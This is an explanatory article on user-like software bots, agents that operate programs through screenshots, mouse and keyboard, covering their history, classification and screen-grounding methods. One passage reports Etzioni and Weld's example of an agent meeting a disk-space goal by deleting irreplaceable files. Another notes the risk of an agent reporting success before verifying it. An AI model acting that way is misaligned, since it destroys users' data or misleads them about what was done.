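# User-like software bots: agents that work through a graphical interface, and how they differ from avatars and other embodied agents

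## What user-like bots are and how they came about

A user-like bot is a software agent that operates a program much as a person would, by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The program's makers do not have to build special access for it. Researchers have worked on these bots for about 25 years, and since 2024 the large AI developers have offered versions that can work in many different programs.

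Suppose someone has moved house and asks such an agent to change the delivery address in a web shop. The agent receives an image of the shop's home page, finds the link to the customer's account and clicks it. On the page that loads, it finds the address form, deletes the old street, types the new one and clicks "Save". Then it looks at the page again to check that the new address is there. If the shop has rejected the postcode, a red message appears beside the field, and the agent has to correct the entry and save again.

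*Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" only for a system that pursues a goal in a loop: it observes its surroundings, updates its internal record of their state and chooses the next step. By this definition, a language model that answers a single question about a screenshot is not an agent. A program's graphical user interface, or GUI, consists of the windows, buttons, menus and text through which a person operates it. In this errand, each image of the shop's page is an observation, the information the agent receives about its environment at one step. The agent's clicks and keystrokes are its actions, which reach the browser as input events: the mouse movements, clicks, scrolls and key presses that the browser or operating system registers.

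An affordance is an action that something makes possible. The psychologist James Gibson used the term in the 1970s when writing about perception in physical surroundings, where seeing a chair includes seeing that one can sit on it. In *Towards Cognitive Bots*, Gidey, Hillmann and colleagues apply the idea to web pages, whose buttons and links afford clicking. The text on a button, such as "Click to submit" in their example, is a signifier, a visible sign of the affordance. An icon without a label may still accept a click, and a greyed-out button may keep its label after it has stopped working. A person can tell at a glance what is clickable, but this is hard for software. Gidey and colleagues call the task of getting from perception to action the transduction problem.

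A user-like bot does not need a visible body to do the errand. An avatar is a visible body in a virtual world, such as a game character, that a person or a program can control. An avatar agent is software that controls an avatar. An embodied agent is any agent that senses and acts through a body, either physical (a robot) or virtual (an avatar).

### The definition

The word "bot" covers chatbots, automated social media accounts, helpers that review code and the "digital workers" of office automation. *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (Gidey, Hillmann and colleagues, 2023) defines user-like bots as bots that perceive and act within a software service through its graphical user interface, using a keyboard and mouse. They work mainly on the web, but they can also work in any desktop application. The paper contrasts this with virtual reality, where agents typically appear as avatars.

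Carlene Lebeuf's 2018 taxonomy of bots describes a bot as an interface that connects users to software services, often by conversation. A chatbot on a shop's website fits that description because it relays requests between the customer and the shop's software. A user-like bot instead takes the customer's place and uses the interface that the shop already has.

The bot is therefore separate from the program it uses. Gidey and colleagues contrast this with designs that build the agent into the platform or turn the web service itself into an agent. Keeping the two separate lets each change without the other. The shop can redesign its account page without telling anyone, and a sufficiently general bot will cope. The same bot can also go on to use a bank's website or a spreadsheet. The drawback is that the bot has to work out from the page how to change an address, whereas a shop that publishes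 an API, a set of commands through which one program calls another without using its screen, tells other programs exactly how to do it.

Terms for neighbouring systems overlap, and authors define them differently. Bai and colleagues treat a GUI agent as a kind of computer-use agent that works mainly through graphical interfaces. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also defines computer-using agents broadly, including those that work only through APIs or typed commands. Product announcements tend to use "computer-use agent" more narrowly, mostly for a user-like bot that runs on a large AI model and can work in many different programs. This narrower sense is more useful for discussing how an agent resembles a user.

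Hu and colleagues say the main reason for an agent to work through the screen is that it can then operate more software. Much old business software, industrial control software and closed-source software has no API, but a person can operate it, so an agent that works as a person does can too. They concede that screens are harder to interpret than text, give less certain feedback and require more computation.

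### The loop of observation and action

Bai and colleagues write the work of such an agent as one line:

a_t ~ π(g, o_t, m_t)

The subscript t is the step number. At one step, for example, the agent has typed the new street into the form but has not yet saved it.

- **g** is the user's goal, here "change my delivery address to 12 Mill Lane". It stays the same throughout the errand.
- **o_t** is the current observation: a screenshot of the form, perhaps together with the browser's own structured record of the page (the document object model, or DOM) or the list of controls that screen readers use (the accessibility tree).
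- **m_t** is memory, what the agent has kept from earlier steps, such as "account page open, old street deleted, new street typed".
- **a_t** is the next action, for instance a click on "Save".
- **π** is the policy, the rule that turns goal, observation and memory into a choice of action. In current agents a large AI model does most of this work.

The sign ~ means that the agent draws its action from a probability distribution. The policy might give clicking "Save" a probability of 0.95 and scrolling down 0.03, with the rest spread over other actions, so two runs from the same starting point can go differently. After the agent acts, the page changes, the agent receives a new observation o_(t+1), and the cycle repeats until the agent stops.

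Agents need memory because the screen doesn't always show what they have done. On many sites, a change-of-address form looks the same just before and just after saving, so an agent with only the current screenshot cannot tell whether it has already clicked the save button.

The line from Bai and colleagues describes the agent but not the shop. Hu and colleagues include the shop by using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model from decision theory. The environment has a state s_t, which includes everything relevant, visible or not, such as the shop's database, the browser's memory and the condition of the network. An observation model, Z(o_t | s_t, a_(t-1)), gives the probability of each observation given the current state and the previous action. A transition function, T(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t), gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action.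 The next state is uncertain because pages load late and connections fail.

The customer in the example cares about the state, which is the address in the shop's database, but the agent sees only the observation. If the connection drops at the wrong moment, the page can still show "12 Mill Lane" while the database holds the old street, and the parcel goes to the old house. Checking is therefore part of the job, and a careful agent would reload the page before reporting success. The gap between state and observation also explains why Hu and colleagues let the policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions. Bai and colleagues write m_t for the part of that history the agent retains.

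Most agents go through similar stages between observation and action, according to Bai and colleagues. They build a usable description of the screen, recall what matters from earlier steps and decide what to do next. They then find the control or screen position that a phrase like "the Save button" refers to, a step called grounding. Finally, they execute the action and verify its effect. Some systems do all this inside a single model, and others divide it among separate modules.

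### From shell commands to the screen

Software agents carried out tasks for people well before they could read a screen. The Internet Softbot ("softbot" is short for "software robot") was a University of Washington program that worked through a UNIX shell, where a user types commands and gets text back, and through the early World Wide Web. Etzioni and Weld (1994) described its tools in robotics terms in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*. Its effectors, the tools it used to act, included ftp for transferring files, telnet for logging in to distant machines, and mail. Its sensors were network services such as archie, gopher and netfind, which it used to look up files, documents and people's e-mail addresses.

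Their main example is the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". The user filled in a form, which the softbot translated into a logical formula. The formula required that the recipient end up with every file that was a memo, had the subject "budget" and did not contain the word "draft". The softbot then had to find out which Mitchell the user meant. Its records of people on the internet were bound to be incomplete, so a single Mitchell in them might not be the only one. It therefore ran a command that listed every Mitchell at the university, and asked the user to choose if there were several.

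The softbot handled the delivery itself with a planner, an algorithm that assembles a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The planner searched a library that listed each tool's preconditions and effects. Netfind, for example, required a person's name and either a city or an institution. If the institution was missing, the softbot made finding it a subgoal and might search bibliographic databases for a technical report by that person. When a service was down, it backtracked and tried another route.

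The softbot had all the parts of the loop, with a goal, observations, memory and actions. But it couldn't use a new service until a programmer had written a logical model of it and rules to guide the search. Etzioni and Weld treated this as a modest job, which it may have been for a few dozen internet utilities, though hardly for every web shop. The softbot also had a graphical interface, where the human filled in the request form.

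Etzioni and Weld also saw that an agent told to reduce disk use below 90% could succeed by deleting irreplaceable files, a danger that still exists. Requiring a correct plan doesn't prevent this, because many correct plans exist and their side effects differ. They wanted softbots to refuse destructive changes and to clean up after themselves, but had not yet implemented these safeguards.

In 1999 and 2000, researchers presented interface softbots, which read the pixels of a display and sent mouse events to ordinary programs. Businesses meanwhile adopted a cruder method, robotic process automation, in which software replays a recorded sequence of clicks or calls. Such tools can act as a user does but perceive little of what is on the screen. Hu and colleagues note that the early ones were brittle, and that a moved button or renamed text field could break the whole sequence.

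### World of Bits and learning from people

Machine learning offered an alternative to hand-written models and recorded scripts. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform on which agents complete web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Building it meant solving two practical problems: getting many varied tasks, and keeping a fixed standard of success on websites that change from day to day.

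The researchers got the tasks from crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online for pay. The workers wrote questions in ordinary language, answerable on a real website, and then demonstrated how to find the answers with keyboard and mouse. The researchers stored the traffic between browser and website during these sessions so that agents could train on an offline approximation of the site, which stayed the same from one attempt to the next.

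Shi and colleagues trained agents by behavioural cloning, in which an agent learns to predict the human demonstrator's next action, and by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. Both methods have problems with long tasks. A cloned agent that makes a small mistake may reach a page that no demonstrator visited, where it has nothing to imitate. Hu and colleagues give the standard result that, with an error rate of ε per step over H steps, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to Hε, but the worst-case cost grows in proportion to H²ε. Ignoring constants, a 1% error rate over 50 steps gives 0.5 for the first and 25 for the second. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an interface task usually arrives only at the end, so the agent cannot tell which of its many clicks helped.

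The trained agents completed a range of the web tasks but performed far worse than people. Gidey and colleagues, who reviewed the platform in 2023, called the results low compared to human users and the tasks low-level, but credited the platform with keeping agents separate from their environment. The agents received the DOM as well as the rendered pixels, so they had more information than a person sees. Hu and colleagues add that agents of this generation often overfitted to the page structures they had trained on, and could not follow complicated instructions.

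On small tasks, the gap closed within five years. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022) combined human demonstrations with reinforcement learning on MiniWoB++, a suite of short browser exercises in clicking, typing, dragging and filling in forms, and its agent matched human performance on average across the suite. But an agent can reach that average while doing badly on some tasks, and booking a flight on a miniature practice page is much easier than on an airline's website. A year later, Gidey and colleagues wrote that bots with the cognition of a human user still did not exist.

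### Computer use as a product

Next, the model behind the policy changed. From 2023, developers had large models that accepted images as well as text and could apply a broad knowledge of language and of what interfaces look like to unfamiliar screens. On 22 October 2024, the AI company Anthropic released the first public test version of computer use in a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), developers could have the model look at a screen, move a cursor, click buttons and type text.

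Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes a model that received screenshots and counted how many pixels, vertically or horizontally, it had to move the cursor to click in the right place. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. The model also made mistakes. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the launch, it accidentally stopped one of the recordings, and the footage was lost. It was slow, had trouble with dragging and zooming, and could miss a notification that appeared only between screenshots.

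OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which used a cloud-based browser to fill out forms and place orders on websites, according to VentureBeat. That July, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented a successor with a whole computer of its own. It could also reach services such as Gmail and GitHub through connections that bypassed the screen, so it was a user-like bot for only part of its work. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could control parts of a user's Mac, according to TechRadar's *Google is bringing Gemini to Mac*. OpenAI made computer use a main feature of GPT-6 Astra that September, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, observed that it was not yet an ordinary part of most people's computer work.

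In late 2026, OpenAI offers always-on agents called Dots, which launched on 29 September (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). Each has its own cloud computer and, at launch, ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Since 19 November, Google's Gemini app for the Mac has been able to operate other programs and web services in a background window while the user watches and approves key actions (Deutscher, 2026, *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app*). Meta's Muse can also work with programs on a Mac and, like Dots, keeps working in the cloud when the user's own machine is offline. Anthropic has Claude Cowork.

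## Deciding which systems count as user-like bots

ChatGPT agent worked only partly through the screen, and many older programs, such as macro recorders and testing tools, click and type on someone's behalf. Whether any of these counts as a user-like bot depends on the test used. Gidey and colleagues proposed a test in their 2023 survey of existing bots, but its results do not fit their own definition. A simpler test follows from that definition.

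### The survey and its eleven systems

The researchers started from about 190 works and narrowed them to eleven systems, which they judged on four criteria.

To count as a software bot, a system had to automate a task, however simple, in a digital environment. It had to start by itself, prompted by changes in its surroundings and by its own goals, although it could also react indirectly to the user's actions. It also had to work from outside the environment, which ruled out fixed components of a platform.

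Gidey and colleagues call agents "user-like" if they either resemble human users or act on behalf of users. With this criterion of user similarity, they wanted to separate bots that behave this way autonomously from all others.

The remaining two criteria concerned cognition. A bot had to use a cognitive architecture, a general design for a mind that specifies functions such as memory, attention and planning and how they work together. It also had to show high-level cognitive abilities, because having such an architecture does not guarantee them.

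Of the eleven systems, nine qualified as software bots, nine used a cognitive architecture and six had the required cognitive abilities. Most failed on user similarity. Only two met both parts of that criterion, and Stan Franklin and colleagues designed both systems in the 1990s. One of them, Virtual Mattie (1996), organised a seminar schedule by e-mail and could handle free-form, incomplete messages from the seminar organisers. It failed only on cognitive abilities.

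Its successor IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent of 1998, was the only system that met every criterion. IDA found new assignments for US Navy sailors who had finished their current ones, and it too communicated by e-mail. Its working memory followed global workspace theory, the psychological theory that the mind's specialised processes share information by broadcasting it through a common workspace. It also had modules for decision-making, attention and emotion.

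PTIME, a personal time manager that learned its user's scheduling preferences, failed on user similarity because it had its own user interface. The CALO meeting assistant, a predecessor of Siri, failed because the researchers regarded it as a conversational interface. A system that worked out what a piece of malware does didn't count as a software bot by their standard, because someone had to start it by hand. World of Bits, whose agents used a keyboard and mouse on web pages, counted as a software bot but met only one part of user similarity and neither of the cognitive criteria.

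### Using the interface and resembling a user

The survey's definition of a user-like bot requires a graphical interface, a keyboard and a mouse. By that definition, World of Bits should count as a user-like bot instead of IDA. IDA exchanged messages with people, and a program can send and receive e-mail without opening a mail window. Sailors who wrote to IDA dealt with it much as they would with a personnel clerk, so it resembled a colleague more than a computer user.

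The definition therefore concerns which interface a bot uses, while the criteria concern how closely the bot resembles a user, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Gidey and colleagues partly concede this when they suspect that the two agents from the 1990s used e-mail for lack of alternatives, and that they met the user-similarity criterion more because of this limitation than because their designers intended it.

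The criterion is also hard to apply consistently. The researchers write that an agent managing a building's energy use shows user similarity because it actively perceives its environment and makes decisions, but in their results table the same agent fails both parts of the criterion.

The fact that only one of the eleven systems qualified does not show how rare user-like bots are. The researchers searched only for bots with some form of cognitive architecture or model, and none of the works they selected used the term "user-like software bot". A present-day agent that changes a delivery address might also fail to qualify, because it acts only after the customer makes a request.

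### Three questions to put to a system

For judging a particular piece of software, the definition is easier to use than the criteria. It comes down to three questions:

1. Does the system perceive what the interface presents to users?
2. Does it act through the inputs users have?
3. Is it separate from the software it operates?

"Interface" here means a graphical one. It includes the picture on the screen and the text and controls that the program shows to people. It excludes the program's memory, its database and network traffic, because users never see them. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) clearly meets this criterion, because it receives screenshots and no privileged information about the state of the computer. It can request the cursor's exact coordinates, which a person would only estimate by eye, but small differences like this are common and needn't disqualify a system.

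Users control software with a mouse and keyboard or, on a phone, with taps, swipes and typed text. Qwen-UI-Agent, described in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), can click, long-press and type on phones, web pages and desktops. It can also run typed commands and call APIs, but when it does these things it is not working as a user-like bot.

One way to check whether an agent is separate from the program it uses is to imagine removing the agent. If a web shop would work unchanged without the bot that shops there, the two are separate. But an assistant that a software company builds into its own word processor, and that formats text by calling the program's internal functions, is part of the word processor.

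Gidey and colleagues describe two other ways to let bots use a platform. Developers can write a bot for one platform's API, but then have to keep adapting it. Or the platform can publish machine-readable descriptions of its affordances, which might require new web standards that every platform would have to follow. Both approaches require someone to set up access for bots first, which a user-like bot doesn't need.

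Lebeuf (2018), in *A Taxonomy of Software Bots*, makes a similar distinction between standalone and platform bots. A standalone bot is not restricted to one platform and can access platforms much as other users do. A platform bot uses access methods that ordinary users don't have, such as an API. This distinction combines two properties that can occur separately: working on more than one platform and having the same kind of access as a user. For example, a macro for one particular accounting program uses the same mouse and keyboard as the accountant, but it is useless anywhere else. The macro still counts as separate from the accounting program because it is not part of it.

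A system that passes all three questions is a user-like bot. A system that never operates the program through the users' inputs is not a user-like bot, however well it reads the page, because reading a form does not fill it in. Systems between these two cases are partly user-like.

Autonomy belongs on a separate scale. A macro that a scheduler starts at midnight needs no prompting but perceives nothing, while the agent in the web shop waits for a request and then reads every page. User-like bots can be anywhere on Lebeuf's range from reactive bots, which respond to a trigger, to proactive bots, which act before anyone has asked, for instance by reminding people that they haven't been to the gym for a few days.

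Whether a system counts also depends on how much of the work a person is doing. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes sessions in which 20 people interacted with a mock agent played by a researcher. Such a set-up contains no bot, but it can look like a user-like bot to someone watching only the screen.

### Two hard cases

An agent that works from the accessibility tree gets a list of controls instead of a picture of the screen. Blind people use the same information, which their screen readers turn into speech or braille, so an agent that reads the tree can still meet the perception criterion for a user-like bot. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise describes computer-use agents as perceiving either screenshots or accessibility trees.

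The details of a particular agent can still weaken the case for calling it user-like. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) tests agents on administrative work in healthcare, and gives some of them only screenshots and others the accessibility tree as well. Both groups have the same actions, such as clicking a button or choosing from a list. The screenshot-only agents must locate each target on the screen, while the agents with the tree pick a target by its test identifier, a label that developers add so that automated tests can find page elements. Screen readers do not announce these labels. The agents with the tree therefore have a more dependable way to point at a button than any user, sighted or blind, and are only partly user-like.

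Reading the full DOM, the browser's record of a page, takes an agent further from what users perceive, because the DOM also contains material that the page never displays. For example, an agent might rely on an internal order number in a hidden field, which the interface doesn't present to any user.

A script that clicks fixed positions has the opposite problem. Suppose an office worker records a macro that clicks "Save" by its screen coordinates. The program receives the same kind of input event as it would from a person's click. Then an update adds a banner at the top, which pushes everything down and puts "Delete" where "Save" used to be. The macro clicks "Delete" because it doesn't check what is on the screen. It passes the questions about inputs and separation but not the one about perception, so it is partly user-like.

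A script can include a little perception. Sikuli, a research tool from 2009, lets a programmer paste a small picture of a button into a script, which then searches the screen for a matching image and clicks where it finds one. Such a script would still work with the banner, but it might not work if the button were redesigned.

Receiving screenshots is also not enough to make a system a user-like bot. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that have learned from demonstrations and carry out a predetermined sequence of actions. Much like a macro, these agents cannot recover when the interface changes. A practical test of perception is to move a button or rename a field and see whether the system changes what it does.

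### Fourteen classes of software

Each verdict below applies only to the example in its row. Another system of the same class can get a different verdict if it connects to the software differently.

| Class | Example | User-like bot? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded macros | AutoHotkey scripts that replay clicks | Partly | They use mouse and keyboard but do not look at the screen |
| Robotic process automation | UiPath robots with a scripted workflow | Partly | They look up the fields named in the workflow and perceive little else |
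| GUI testing tools | Monkey, a test program for Android | Partly | It sends random taps and key presses without looking at the result |
| Browser scripts | Selenium scripts | Partly | They click and type in a real browser but find their targets in the page's code |
| Crawlers | Googlebot | No | It reads pages and requests the addresses they link to, without using the controls |
| Chatbots and voice assistants | Alexa | No | It talks with its user and sends commands to services and devices |
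| API and command-line agents | The Internet Softbot | No | It worked through typed commands and network services |
| Social media bots | A Twitter bot that posts through the API | No | It has an account as people do, but does not operate the site's pages |
| Game bots | OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2 | No | It received the state of the game as data and returned commands through an API |
| Browser agents that read the DOM | Agents with the accessibility tree in *HealthAdminBench* | Partly | They pick targets by labels that no user perceives |
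| Phone agents | Qwen-UI-Agent | Yes, when it uses the screen | It taps and types; its typed commands and API calls do not count |
| Computer-use agents | The agent in *SCALECUA* | Yes | It sees screenshots and uses mouse and keyboard |
| Simulated users for usability tests | UXAgent | Partly | It acts in a real browser but reads a simplified version of the page's code |
| Cognitive models that operate real interfaces | ACT-R models with JSegMan | Yes | They find targets by matching images on the screen, and move the mouse |

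The two kinds of resemblance are easy to confuse in social media bots. *Social Bots* (2017) describes a framework for human-like behaviour and an experiment in which 30 bots gained followers on Twitter and spread harmless content. The outcome of such an experiment depends on how an account looks to other people on the platform. They see its posts and whom it follows, but cannot tell from these whether the software clicked a button or sent a command. Whether a bot fools its followers therefore does not settle whether it counts as user-like, which depends on how it operates the website.

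Game bots vary just as much. An agent that plays using the screen image and keyboard and mouse input can qualify on all three questions. If it controls a character, it is also an avatar agent.

The last two classes in the table exist because researchers want software that resembles people. UXAgent sends simulated visitors with different backgrounds through a website, so that designers can find problems before they recruit real participants. ACT-R is a long-established computer model of human thinking. JSegMan gives it simulated eyes and hands for working in ordinary programs. The malware system in the 2023 survey also used part of ACT-R, but it isn't a user-like bot, because it analysed data without using a graphical interface.

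### How other classifications draw the line

Lebeuf classifies bots by many independent properties, which she groups under the bot's environment, the bot itself and its interactions. Her scheme can therefore describe a bot's memory, initiative, honesty and lifespan without forcing the bot into a single category. It covers far more than user-like bots, since her definition of a bot also includes chatbots. She suggests that a name or a personality can separate a bot from an ordinary script, so a macro called "Betty" might qualify as a bot.

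Her categories are too coarse to identify user-like bots. Under "sense" she records only whether a bot perceives something in its environment, and under "act" only whether it changes something. An agent that looks at screenshots therefore gets the same entries as one that reads a database. Only the distinction between standalone and platform bots captures some of the difference. In 2018 most of the bots she discusses worked by conversation or through APIs, so few would have fit finer categories for using screens and mice.

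Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, supply that detail. They reviewed 87 agents and sorted what each one observes into images of the screen, text descriptions of the screen, and indirect information such as the contents of files. They sorted actions into four types:

- mouse, touch and keyboard actions at a position on the screen
- direct access to a control by its identifier
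- ready-made commands for a task, such as "send email"
- program code that the agent writes and then runs

An agent that sees screen images and uses mouse, touch and keyboard actions clearly passes on perception and inputs. One that reads a PowerPoint file and changes it by running code fails on both. Most combinations in between count as "partly". A review of papers from 2018 to 2024 includes all of these kinds, and the in-between combinations were common. Of its 87 agents, 35 relied on text descriptions alone, and direct access to controls was the most common type of action. By 2024, images had become the most common kind of observation, so newer agents are probably more user-like on average.

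Sager and colleagues also leave out some systems that would qualify under the three questions. They consider only agents that use deep learning, which excludes macros, scripted office bots and cognitive models such as ACT-R, and they also exclude game-playing and software-testing agents. Their category therefore depends on how an agent was made and what it is for, as well as how it reaches the program. This scope is reasonable for a review of a research field, but a website operator trying to identify what is clicking the site's buttons would also need to consider macros.

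Wang and colleagues also use "computer-use agent" in the broad sense, which includes agents that work through a command line. Such agents are an awkward case for the definition of user-like bots, because people use command lines too. The Internet Softbot, for example, used a command line much as an expert would. If "interface" included command lines, the Softbot would pass all three questions.

Restricting the category to graphical interfaces is a convention, but it is useful to people who supervise agents, because the type of interface affects how easily they can detect and undo mistakes. A command usually returns a code that shows whether it succeeded, whereas an agent that clicks has to judge from the next screenshot whether anything happened. Many graphical programs ask for confirmation before deleting something or offer an undo button, but Wang and colleagues point out that some typed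 commands destroy data immediately.

Other common labels do not concern the interface. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares several labels using one job, updating a business report when new data arrive. "Long-horizon agent" refers to keeping track of the job over many steps, and "office agent" refers to producing the workbook, report and slides. A system that fits both labels can also be a "computer-use agent", but only that label refers to finding the right cells on the screen, editing them and confirming that the program has saved the change.

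Product marketing is even less precise. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reviewed 102 products sold as AI agents and found three overlapping uses. Some products operate other software for the user, some create documents and other content, and some provide analysis and advice. Only those that operate other software match the description of a user-like bot, in which a model reads the screen and a controller simulates human input. A buyer who sees "AI agent" on a product page still has to find out how the product interacts with other software.

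You can't tell from a system's test scores whether it works through a graphical interface or an API. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) treats the two as different ways to do the same job and compares them using the same model, tasks and software operations. On tasks from four competitions, the results with the two interfaces were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the graphical interface did better in two of the four.

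## Reading the screen

Before an agent can click "Save" on an address form, it has to work out that the page contains a button, that clicking it will store the address, and where to click. This is the transduction problem that Gidey and colleagues describe. One difficulty is that the same affordance looks different across sites and can change with any redesign. A save button may be a blue rectangle with a word on it, a floppy-disk icon or a tick in a corner. Early interface softbots looked for controls with hand-written image-processing rules. Current agents use a large model to recognize controls, but their developers still have to decide what input to give the model, and every option omits some information.

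### What an agent can read

A screenshot is a grid of coloured pixels that shows what a sighted user sees at that moment, including the layout and the grey of a disabled button. Kulikowski and More note in *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide for web developers, that such cues carry meaning. An agent will probably treat a big "Delete" button with more caution than a small "Help" link.

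A screenshot shows only what is visible in the window, and it doesn't list the controls or show where links lead. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll and look again before it can choose a button further down. An agent that reads the page's structure may have that button in its input from the start.

Models process text and images in small units called tokens, and the number of tokens largely determines what a step costs. Whether screenshots are slow and expensive to analyse, as Kulikowski and More say, depends on the alternative. Bai and colleagues cite a screenshot agent, Aguvis, that needed 1,196 input tokens per step, where text-based agents needed roughly 4,000 to 6,000. Screenshots are also available on every platform, so *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of computer-use agents on several operating systems, uses them alone in its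 main experiments and treats accessibility data as optional.

The model usually receives the DOM as HTML, the markup that describes a web page. HTML shows how elements nest, so an agent can tell that a "Buy now" button inside a product's box belongs to that product. It also includes content that a person would have to scroll to or could not see at all. But it can miss things that are obvious on the screen. If a page draws a map on a canvas, an area that a program fills with pixels directly, the HTML contains the canvas but none of the buttons drawn on it. Developers can also build a button out of a div, a general-purpose container, and an agent that reads only the markup may not recognise it as a button.

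HTML is by far the longest of these inputs. Pages in WorkArena, a test of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, and Bai and colleagues mention raw DOM inputs of up to 800,000. Much of this is useless to the agent. Gidey, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Representation and Recognition for Autonomous Agents*, cite studies in which scripts, styles, trackers and similar markup often made up 80–90% of the tokens. Their DOM Transduction Pattern is a general design for removing it. A separate component sits between the page and the main model and typically does four things:

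1. It cleans the DOM by deleting tags that no task needs, such as scripts and style rules.
2. It prunes content that is irrelevant to the current task, such as product recommendations when the goal is to change an address.
3. It rewrites the remainder in a shorter notation.
4. It has a smaller language model summarise the result before the larger one reads it.

The output is a "Page Affordance Model", a compact description of what the page lets the agent do. For the address form, it might list the text fields for street and postcode, the "Save" button and their places in the form. The paper describes the pattern without testing it, and warns that pruning too aggressively can remove elements the agent needs. If a filter discards the red message beside the postcode, for instance, the agent has no explanation for why the form won't save. Other researchers have built similar tools. Bai and colleagues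 report that one of them, Prune4Web, can cut a page with more than 500 candidate elements to fewer than 20. That makes the agent's choice much easier, provided the right element is among those left.

The accessibility tree is a condensed version of the page that gives each control's role, name and state. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints the same wiki page in several forms, including a tree in which one entry has the number 7, the role "link", the name "HomePage" and the states "clickable" and "visible". An agent can refer to the link by its number. On WorkArena, the tree averaged 6,720 input tokens per step, compared with 56,653 for HTML.

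How much the tree contains depends on the people who built the program. *Region4Web* (2026) says the tree gives weaker information for canvas drawings and markup without meaningful tags, and *Tactile* (2026) says real applications often expose trees that are incomplete, out of date or misleading. An icon whose developer never gave it a name may appear only as "button". Blind people who use screen readers encounter the same gaps. The tree also loses the layout that a sighted user sees. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) found that a tree flattened into a list does not separate an open dialog box from the page behind it, so agents may try to use controls that the dialog is blocking.

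Some agents receive a screenshot in which a program has detected the controls and drawn a numbered box around each. Apart from these labels, the picture is close to what a person sees. The model answers with a number instead of a position, so it can choose only among the controls that have a number. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which the toolbar icon that the instruction asks for has no number.

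Many agents combine these sources because each has different gaps. Kulikowski and More describe agents that take a list of controls from the DOM and the accessibility tree, then compare it with the rendered page. *Tactile* proposes that agents prefer the accessibility tree, then text recognised in the screenshot, then visual judgement. On WorkArena, adding a screenshot to the tree raised the input only from 6,720 to 7,446 tokens. But *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that adding a tree to a screenshot can increase the input by up to thousands of tokens per step, which matters most in long tasks.

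### From "the Save button" to a position

An agent that has numbered controls can finish grounding by naming one. It might ask for the text "12 Mill Lane" in element 12, and the browser software finds that element and fills it in. An agent that has only a screenshot must produce a position, which takes more steps:

1. The agent's software captures the screen and often shrinks the picture before the model receives it.
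2. The model looks for anything that fits "the Save button". If the page has one save button for the address and another for newsletter settings, it has to use the surrounding text to choose.
3. The model outputs a point. Some models use a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen.
4. The software converts the point into screen pixels and sends the click.

Suppose the model outputs (640, 250) and the screen is 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high. The horizontal position is 640/1000 × 1920 = 1228.8, which rounds to 1229, and the vertical position is 250/1000 × 1080 = 270, so the software clicks at pixel (1229, 270). If it clicked at pixel (640, 250) without converting the coordinates, the click would land far to the left of the button, even though the model had located the button correctly.

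Shrinking the picture, by contrast, magnifies errors in position and removes detail. If the software halves the width and height of a 2560 by 1440 pixel screenshot, an error of 3 pixels in the picture becomes 6 on the screen. That is enough to move a click from the centre of a checkbox 12 pixels wide to its edge. The checkbox is also just 6 pixels wide in the shrunken picture, which may be too few to show whether it has a tick.

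Fu and colleagues state the task formally:

G(I, g) = p

Here I is the screenshot, g is the instruction and p is the predicted point. The prediction is correct if p lies inside the target's bounding box, a rectangle around the control. A click one pixel outside the box fails, even if the model identified the right button.

One remedy is to zoom in. The software cuts out part of the screenshot and enlarges it, the model picks a point in the enlarged crop, and the software converts that point to screen coordinates. If the crop's top left corner is at (1600, 300) on the screen and the software enlarges it to four times its original width and height, a point at (200, 120) in the enlarged crop corresponds to (1600 + 200/4, 300 + 120/4), or (1650, 330), on the screen. An error of 3 pixels in the enlarged crop is less than 1 pixel on the screen.

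Zooming fails if the crop leaves out the target. Some methods centre each crop on the model's first guess, so a bad guess can leave the target out of every later view. In Fu and colleagues' GUI-Lens, the model chooses the region and its size, using a list of recognised text and detected controls. It can then check a picture with the proposed click marked on it, and if it rejects the click, it starts again from the full screen. Zooming and checking take extra model calls. Bai and colleagues report that one zooming method, RegionFocus, increased the number of steps by almost 20%.

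Developers usually train models for grounding in two stages. In supervised training, the model receives screenshots with descriptions and learns to output the correct positions. In reinforcement learning, it proposes a position and earns a reward if the point falls inside the target's box. Hu and colleagues class this as a reward that a program can check, so nobody has to judge each attempt by hand. *Seg2Click* (2026) instead trains a model to mark the whole clickable area. This suits the task because a click anywhere in a wide text field works as well as one at its exact centre.

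### Small targets

ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding on professional software, where controls are small and close together. It has 1,581 items from 23 applications on three operating systems, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). The applications include Photoshop and Visual Studio Code, and the screens often exceed 3000 by 2000 pixels. The agent gives only one position per item, so scores don't directly measure whether it can finish a whole task.

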